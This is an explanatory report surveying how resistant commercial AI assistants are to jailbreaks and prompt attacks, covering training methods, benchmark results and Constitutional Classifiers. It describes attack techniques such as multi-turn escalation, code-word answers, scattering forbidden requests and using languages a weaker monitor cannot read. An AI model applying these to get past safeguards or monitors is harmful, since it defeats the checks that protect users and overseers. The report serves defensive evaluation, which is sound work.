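The human test is the most demanding of these because the attackers could keep refining their attempts. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and offered a bounty for each task, usually $510, to be split among those who defeated it. The attackers made about 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded less often, though they defeated it on more than one task in ten. An automated attacker also improved steadily as it practised against a frozen copy of the retrained model. The perfect score on prompt injection comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

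The result on conflicts between developer and user matters most to a deployer, but a 95% success rate doesn't mean that the model will follow the shop's refund policy 95% of the time. Many of these tests involve an explicit conflict, such as a user asking for a secret that the developer has told the model to keep, while the conflict in a polite request for a late refund is less obvious.

Training of this kind can also teach a model to refuse whenever a message looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. When they left these out, the model's helpfulness score on safety-related questions fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

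Another method trains the model to work out which instructions take priority before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a second model rewrote half of the user messages so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model being trained had to reason about how the two related before carrying out the task. Guo and colleagues object that the attack messages stay fixed, which makes them less adversarial, and that the resulting model is more prone to needless refusals. There is less evidence about tool use. *IH-Benchmark* points out that an earlier test, IHEval, gave models ready-made tool calls and results, whereas a shop's assistant chooses which tools to run.

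### Judging the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how easily this goes wrong. They sent OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded more like a plan, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

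OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges what the answer contains. In its first stage, the model learns from examples to consult a written policy and choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, each between 0 and 1. An answer full of dangerous detail has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that directs the user to a qualified professional might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, and so earn 0.6. Because helpfulness and safety multiply, the model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being more helpful. Hiding the purpose of a request should also gain an attacker less, although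 the policy still tells the model to refuse when somebody openly states an intention to cause harm.

OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to requests with an unclear purpose and was about as safe on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

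Safe-completion training also made failures less serious. On questions about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training doesn't account for the whole difference. The prompts were also samples of normal use, not attacks that were adapted until one succeeded, so the results are better evidence about ambiguous requests than about determined jailbreaking.

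Some researchers want to keep the distinction between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) agrees that refusal-centred training can be shallow and brittle, but proposes keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. Neither method is likely to help much with a refund on day 41, because the provider's safety policies don't cover a shop's returns policy.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

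A provider can also try to stop the model from learning a dangerous skill, because a jailbreak that gets past a refusal still can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text on biological topics with dangerous uses out of the training data, and found no loss of general ability. The filtered models scored poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. Their scores stayed low through as many as 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore that knowledge.

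Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied the idea to hacking when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that a developer is less able to restrict or monitor such a model once copies have spread, so safeguards that depend on the developer's servers are of little use. NIST had found that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from trying to develop attacks on software during official tests.

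In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the model's hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each flaw. The version trained on the full data exploited 90.5% of the flaws, and the released version exploited 81.0%.

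The removal therefore had a real but modest effect. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the released model scores far higher than its predecessor despite the missing data. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* that the model matched one of Anthropic's strongest systems from June on three new simulated networks.

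The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from the subject matter. Facts about dangerous organisms are in a fairly separate part of the literature, and a model doesn't need them for most of its work. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skills as repairing one, so a company can remove only a limited amount of that knowledge before the model gets worse at programming. A shop's rules are an extreme case, because an assistant that can issue proper refunds must also know how to issue improper ones.

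### Fine-tuning by the deployer

Deployers may train a finished model further on their own material, for instance to teach it their company's tone. This can quickly undo the provider's safety training. Qi and colleagues trained the safe version of Llama-2-7B on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most for the first few tokens, where the effect of the safety training had been concentrated.

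Earlier experiments by Qi and others found that fine-tuning on harmless material could also weaken safety, which matters to shops that would never train an assistant on harmful answers. A plausible example is a set of friendly support conversations in which the agent nearly always does what the customer asks. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage from harmful material by limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first few tokens of a response. A shop that can't control training this closely can at least repeat its safety tests afterwards, because the provider's published results are for the model before the shop fine-tuned it.

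### The same attack under a different system prompt

A system prompt can also change a model's resistance, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open models with three established attack methods. For each method, they prepared the attack messages once, against a model in its default state, and then sent the same messages to the model under five other system prompts. These prompts gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious or an outgoing one, and did not mention safety. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request under all six conditions.

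Attack success rates varied widely with the personality described in the system prompt. One attack succeeded against Llama-2-7B on 2% of requests by default and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious character. But another attack's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under one of the personalities.

Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, but the size of the individual changes is better evidence that the system prompt matters. If the default were one of six interchangeable conditions, at least one of the others would beat it by chance five times out of six, or in about 17.5 of the 21 combinations. The attacks had been tuned to the default, however, so it ought to have had the highest rate more often than one time in six.

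No personality was safe in general. The conscientious one raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points, but raised another's by only four and didn't change the third's. The team also tried 15 role descriptions shared online, of the kind a deployer might write. On a model where the attack succeeded 14% of the time by default, a philosophy tutor description raised that rate by 50 points and a performance engineer description lowered it by 10. Either change would have been hard to predict from the text.

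The team found a possible explanation in the model's internal state just before it began its answer. That state already indicated whether the attack would succeed, and system prompts that moved it further in one direction had higher attack success rates (a correlation of 0.94). This correlation doesn't establish that the shift caused the attacks to succeed.

All seven models are small and several years old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the assistants that companies buy today. A provider's test under a default prompt may not show how a company's product will behave, so the company should test with the system prompt it intends to use.

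Adding safety rules to the system prompt is only a partial solution. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a new rule might raise refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90%, and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 15%. The shop would then block more attacks largely because the model refuses more requests in general, including harmless ones from customers.

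### Long conversations, reasoning settings and new versions

These experiments offer less evidence about long conversations. Park and colleagues say earlier messages could alter a model's resistance, but they tested only system prompts. Xu and colleagues describe a family of attacks that build up context over several turns and gradually lead the model towards a prohibited answer. The research on opening words suggests why this might work, since each compliant reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. Single-message tests can't show how large the effect is, which limits their relevance to support assistants that often deal with a customer over many turns.

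Many current models can also reason more or less before they answer, and deployers may reduce the reasoning to save time and money. OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches the model to consult the policy while reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short could plausibly weaken the safeguard. This is an inference from the training method, and Cisco's comparison of reasoning modes provides more direct evidence. Settings that control randomness also matter. Qi and colleagues note that repeated sampling under varied settings can eventually produce an answer that doesn't open with a refusal. When Park and colleagues varied the randomness, the differences between system prompts persisted, though the pattern depended on the attack.

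A new model version can change resistance in ways that a single score doesn't show. Under one attack, the success rates in the default state were almost identical, at 88% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across all six system prompts, the older model's rate stayed between 72% and 88%, while the newer one's ranged from 38% to 90%. Park and colleagues summarise this spread with an indicator equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates, which gives 0.881 for the older model and 0.621 for the newer one. A deployer that compared only the default scores would not have expected its system prompt to matter much more after the upgrade.

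Deployers may also need to change their own defences when a model is retrained. Guo and colleagues tested simple defences, such as repeating the higher-ranking instructions after the user's message or having a second model rewrite the answer. Several of these made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant and only slightly reduced its ability. On the retrained version, they added little resistance and reduced ability more, and some made the model both less resistant and less capable. A business that keeps its old defences when it moves to a better-trained model could therefore end up with a weaker product than if it had removed them.

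## How resistant are commercial assistants now, and what do the scores measure?

The best-defended assistants now refuse nearly every individual attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons. But skilled, persistent attackers have broken every system that Britain's AI Security Institute has tested, and some models released in 2026 can be broken with publicly known techniques that require few resources. Resistance varies between providers, subjects, and settings of the same model. Results from different tests are also hard to compare because each tester chooses its own attacks and definition of success.

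### Single messages and longer conversations

Most safety tests send a model one message and grade the reply, but a real attacker can try again after a refusal. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking and security company Cisco, tested both situations on 15 closed models, whose weights are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The researchers also ran 1,456 conversations, containing 6,986 attacks in all, in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request, split it into parts or build up to it gradually.

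Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The table gives the results for eight of the 15.

| Model | Single prompts | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
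| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The ranking changes a great deal between the two columns. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did about equally badly on single prompts, but in longer conversations Grok had the worst result of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite the best. A company comparing only their single-prompt scores would have missed this difference. Conley and Chang suggest that a person should review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as eight of the 15 do.

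They attribute much of the difference to persistence, but the Nova results suggest another cause. A longer conversation ought to give an attacker at least as many chances as a single message, yet all three Nova models resisted better in conversations, by 26 to 35 points. The two halves of the test probably used different material, so GPT-5.4's ninefold rise may be partly due to harder requests. Conley and Chang cite other evidence that extra turns matter, a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues that found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one.

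The comparison between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast is cleaner because only the reasoning setting changed. The success rate of multi-turn attacks was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on. That is a large difference for a setting that a deployer might turn off to get faster and cheaper replies, but it comes from one model, and the effect could be much smaller in others.

Small differences in the right-hand column mean little. If Cisco divided the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466 of them, in about 97 conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points if all 466 attacks are independent. But attacks within one conversation share a topic and a history. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be about 97 observations, and the margin would be about 6 points. The test clearly separates Gemini 3 Pro from the Claude models, but it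 can't reliably rank the eight models between 7.9% and 16.2%.

The differences between models were also much larger than those between methods of attack. The five strategies that Conley and Chang compared succeeded 20% to 30% of the time on average across the models. Within each strategy, the success rates against the most and least resistant models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. For a deployer, choosing the model therefore matters more than guessing which strategy an attacker will use.

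Cisco tested the models without deployers' system prompts or filters, so the rates don't describe finished products. It also chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed, and it warns against treating the results as estimates of how often failures happen in practice. Some of the prohibited content was fairly mild. Profanity, for example, had one of the highest success rates on single prompts. An assistant that swears would embarrass a parcel company, but that is less serious than explaining how to make a weapon.

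Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI Defense, a security product for companies that use AI. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the findings will inform that product. Conley and Chang's conclusion that businesses need protection outside the model is therefore also an argument for buying products like AI Defense. This is a reason to look for other testers' results, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

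### Results for newer models

Most of the models in Cisco's test now have successors. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests new releases with attacks it collects through public contests, and keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt, either a single message or a conversation, gets help with chemical or biological weapons. These are the results for three models from November 2026.

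| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also held a public contest from November 16 to 27 in which people attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

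Attack success rates from Cisco's and Gray Swan's tests are not directly comparable. Cisco's test covers many subjects, including some that providers defend lightly, while Gray Swan's covers one that they defend heavily, and the two tests also differ in their attacks and marking. The difference between GPT-5.4's 24.7% in Cisco's test and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% in Gray Swan's therefore doesn't show that OpenAI made its models 17 times more resistant in half a year. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are a common mistake, and that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that measure different things.

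FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, avoided this problem by running the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from known techniques, and experts put together another 500.

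| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The cost estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend on random search before finding a universal jailbreak. For the two models that withstood the attacks, it is only a statistical lower limit. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. It also claims that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack that other providers already defend against.

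Newer versions weren't always more resistant. The experts' attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats, none of which worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, compares each system with itself. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* starts from a system's grade on plainly worded harmful requests. The testers then apply publicly known jailbreaks and mark the answers by the same rules. They report

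resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack.

MLCommons tested 39 models with text or with text and images, and all of them scored lower under attack than without an attack. In the text results, three systems earned the grade "Very Good" and none earned "Excellent". MLCommons removed the systems' names, so a business can't use the results to choose a supplier.

A small gap between an assistant's safety scores with and without an attack can also be misleading. Suppose one assistant's score falls from 95 to 85 under attack and another's falls from 60 to 58. The second has the smaller gap, but the first is safer in both conditions. A buyer needs both scores as well as the difference between them.

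### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists need to break a system's safeguards. This has an advantage over a fixed list of attacks, because the specialists can study the defences and invent new attacks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. The information they obtained was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

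However, the time needed to jailbreak leading systems rose sharply. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak to the first system. The second required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need far longer.

The increase is much smaller in other areas. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The time needed to break the latest models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.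 The attackers have also become more skilled, so a constant time could mean that the defences have improved.

A later result suggests that stronger protection has spread beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, far longer than the ten minutes Davies had given for less protected subjects. This is only one result, and the article doesn't describe how the team measured success.

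These times don't measure how long a customer would need to get an improper refund from the kitchenware shop. The institute tests the prohibitions that providers defend most heavily, and in the tests of company policy described earlier, it was much easier to get assistants to break ordinary commercial rules.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Davies says the evidence so far suggests that models have become harder to jailbreak mainly because of effort and investment by the companies. The companies have funded training aimed at jailbreaks, separate classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of newly discovered weaknesses. Some researchers had instead expected resistance to improve as models became more intelligent, because they would understand what an attacker was trying to do.

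Part of the evidence comes from a public competition that the institute and Gray Swan ran in 2025, in which people attacked AI agents in a variety of situations. The institute compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly more resistant, but differences in those scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

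A weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that investment made the difference, because many other factors could have. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability, and Davies calls it flawed. The contrast between five hours and ten minutes is stronger evidence, because it concerns a single model. The model's general intelligence was the same whether the attacker asked about biology or something else, so intelligence can't explain why one subject took 30 times as long. Investment probably explains much of the gap, but the UK AI Security Institute gives another reason. Subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend, because a provider can block more requests without inconveniencing honest users.

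A more capable model can be easier to attack if its other defences don't improve too. For example, an attacker might write prompts in a language that the model can process but a weaker monitoring model can't.

According to Conley and Chang's summary, *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including those for resistance to fixed attacks, correlate closely with a model's general ability and the amount of computing used to train it. Resistance to attacks that adapt to the model was much less closely related to ability. The competition's weak correlation between ability and resistance fits this pattern, because its human attackers could adapt.

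When a provider reports better resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks, its new model may be more capable without being better defended. If so, the added resistance might disappear once attackers adjust their methods.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Fixed attacks are cheap, and a tester can repeat them exactly on every model and every new version. This let Timm and colleagues compare four providers fairly. They left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers because these are more complex and expensive. They also rewrote the jailbreaks they found online, since providers often patch the exact wording of a popular one without fixing the underlying weakness. A test that used only the published wording could make a model look more secure than it is.

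The two models with no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test may still have some, and FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The team's techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways, and it tried 1,000 of these at random. When a random sample of n contains no successes, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or 300,000 out of 100 million combinations. The experts' 500 attacks also failed, so the real number may be far lower or even zero, but the random search alone can't establish that.

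Against the weaker models, the experts' attacks were much more successful than random search. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the attacks from the random search were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. Neither set of attacks was adaptive, so the whole difference came from knowing in advance which techniques tend to work. The experts mostly did better in the areas where random search had done well, which suggests that low-effort automated testing can locate a model's weak points even though it underestimates how weak they are.

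The retrained GPT-5-Mini described in the previous section likewise did better against fixed attacks than against people who could keep revising their attempts.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so another model usually acts as the judge. Its mistakes go straight into the score. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

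measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human reviewers, they found that it had missed 21 of 85 real successes on Gemini, so it detected about three-quarters of them. At that rate, if the judge never counted a failure as a success, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 68%. That is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, so the number of universal jailbreaks for Gemini may be too low.

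For a highly resistant model, false alarms matter more. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, the judge recognises 75% of successes, and it wrongly flags 2% of failures. The measured rate is then

0.75 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.7%,

nearly three times the true rate, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. The best current models score around 1% to 3%, so an error of this size could decide their order.

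In its 2026 guidance on designing jailbreak tests, MLCommons warns that a judge with a low average error rate may still consistently fail on one family of attacks, and recommends checking each family separately. For instance, an attack that disguises the answer as well as the request could mislead both the model's safeguards and the judge. Conley and Chang used the success labels in Cisco's data without rechecking them, so their report doesn't estimate this error.

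Even when a model is correctly judged to have complied, its answer may not be useful. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the compliance it measures may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A model that confidently gives invented instructions has broken its provider's rule without helping the attacker. This would not count as a successful jailbreak under Xu and colleagues' definition.

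Success rates also treat all successes alike, so a jailbreak that unlocks one mildly rude answer counts as much as a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to CVSS, which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws.

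A model can get a perfect resistance score by refusing everything. To prevent this, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The company tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. Testing without classifiers reflects what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it may underestimate the resistance of a product that adds its own filters to an open-weight model.

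### The effect of trying again

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts cost almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and n = 50, the formula gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table shows the results for that rate and for the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's November contest.

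| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula also shows how two testers can report very different numbers for the same model. One might report the average success rate per attempt, 2%, and the other the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 50 tries, 64%. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who compared them without knowing they measured different things would think one model was 32 times as vulnerable as the other.

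Real attempts are not independent, partly because requests differ in difficulty, so the true chance can be much lower or higher than the formula gives. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds at least once in 50 attempts falls from 64% to about 44%. If only one request in ten can succeed, with a 20% chance each time, it falls to about 10%. Sending the same message again may also be nearly useless if the model's settings allow little randomness, because the model tends to repeat the same refusal.

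However, attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success on later attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 2% chance and each refusal reveals enough to raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. The institute's specialists spend hours on a system for this reason. Because their later attempts build on what they learned from earlier ones, the average success rate across all attempts would be a poor guide to the final result.

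Attempts within a single conversation also affect one another. Compliant replies can lead to more compliance, as explained in the previous section, and a series of refusals may make the next refusal more likely. Cisco's rates are per attack, and the average conversation contained nearly five attacks. Claude Opus 4.5's 11% rate could therefore mean that about 11% of conversations contained a success, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, or more than half, if they were spread as widely as possible.

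Providers and deployers can also limit the number of attempts. Some providers try to identify and ban malicious users, and a deployer can restrict how many messages each customer may send. In the simple calculation, stopping an attacker after 10 attempts instead of 50 reduces the chance of success from 64% to 18%. These limits help less if the attacker can open new accounts or practise elsewhere on the same model.

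Attackers can also share working jailbreaks. Someone given a universal jailbreak, as FAR.AI defines the term, would succeed on the first attempt more than 75% of the time with requests in the affected domain, until the provider fixed the weakness.

For a business, the expected number of successful attempts is sometimes more useful than the chance of at least one, and it can be calculated even if the attempts aren't independent. If the kitchenware shop receives 100 hostile attempts a month and they succeed 2% of the time on average, it should expect two successes a month. When the attempts are closely related, there may be several months with few or no successes, then one in which dozens of people use the same trick. To make this estimate, the shop would need to know how many hostile attempts it receives and how often they succeed against its own rules, and none of the published tests measures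 either.

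## What do filters outside the model add?

Safety classifiers can stop many of the jailbreaks that get past a model's own training. In one of Anthropic's tests, they blocked about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and newer versions cost very little to run. But a classifier covers only the subjects that its makers trained it on. Most commercial classifiers screen for content such as weapons, violence and hate speech, so they would not flag a refund that a shop doesn't owe.

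### How a safety classifier works

A classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Many classifiers are language models trained for this one task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic built its own. The company began with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects is essential because it keeps the classifier from blocking harmless questions that come close to a forbidden subject.

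A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each item on both lists. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same meaning in many forms. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier estimates, after every token the model writes, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

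A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more honest users. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 honest messages and 10 attacks. A threshold of 0.9 might block seven attacks and one honest message, while 0.5 might block nine attacks and 20 honest messages. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. The right balance depends on the danger, and Anthropic chose a larger safety margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for those on its other models.

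Because the classifier is separate from the assistant, the provider can update it without retraining the assistant. The provider changes the rules, generates new examples and trains the classifier again. Retraining the assistant to refuse one more subject could change how it answers everything else. When American and British government testers found weaknesses, Anthropic used their findings to make targeted improvements to its filters. The drawback for a deployer is that its product may start refusing different messages even though the model version hasn't changed.

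### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype of its filters by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service, so it wasn't fit for use in a product.

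One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak resulted from a software fault. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after the output classifier flagged the answer. A filter's protection therefore also depends on the software that acts on its flags.

For the next version, Anthropic used smaller classifiers, recalibrated their thresholds and greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects. It tested this version on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

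The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or 19 more refusals, which is too few to be statistically significant. This increase applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader weapons rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. A provider that adds more subjects to a classifier should therefore expect it to block more honest users.

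Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of defence contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference, probably because the participants had already disguised their requests to get past other safeguards. These classifiers were the strict prototype's. The improved version did even better on the same prompts, with far fewer refusals, but that result is weaker evidence because nobody had designed the prompts to defeat that version.

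In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a version of its first-generation classifiers that was meant to block questions about chemical weapons. The test ran for a week and offered prizes. The 339 participants who got past at least the first of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automated grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. The system held for five days. Then four people obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

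### The 2026 system

Anthropic's further testing found a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in code words. The answer then looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of an answer together with the conversation that led to it.

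Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against a rebuilt version of the old system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but the difference could be luck, because 226,000 queries at the old rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities.

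The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run than the old system. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of the traffic goes on to the second check, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

In the first version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of using the expensive classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, the total cost fell to less than a fifth of the single exchange classifier's. False alarms at the first stage matter less because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

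The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the assistant's internal activity as it writes. The model produces a long list of numbers, a, for each token anyway. The probe multiplies them by a learned set of weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the result into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In an example based on two of Google's open models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

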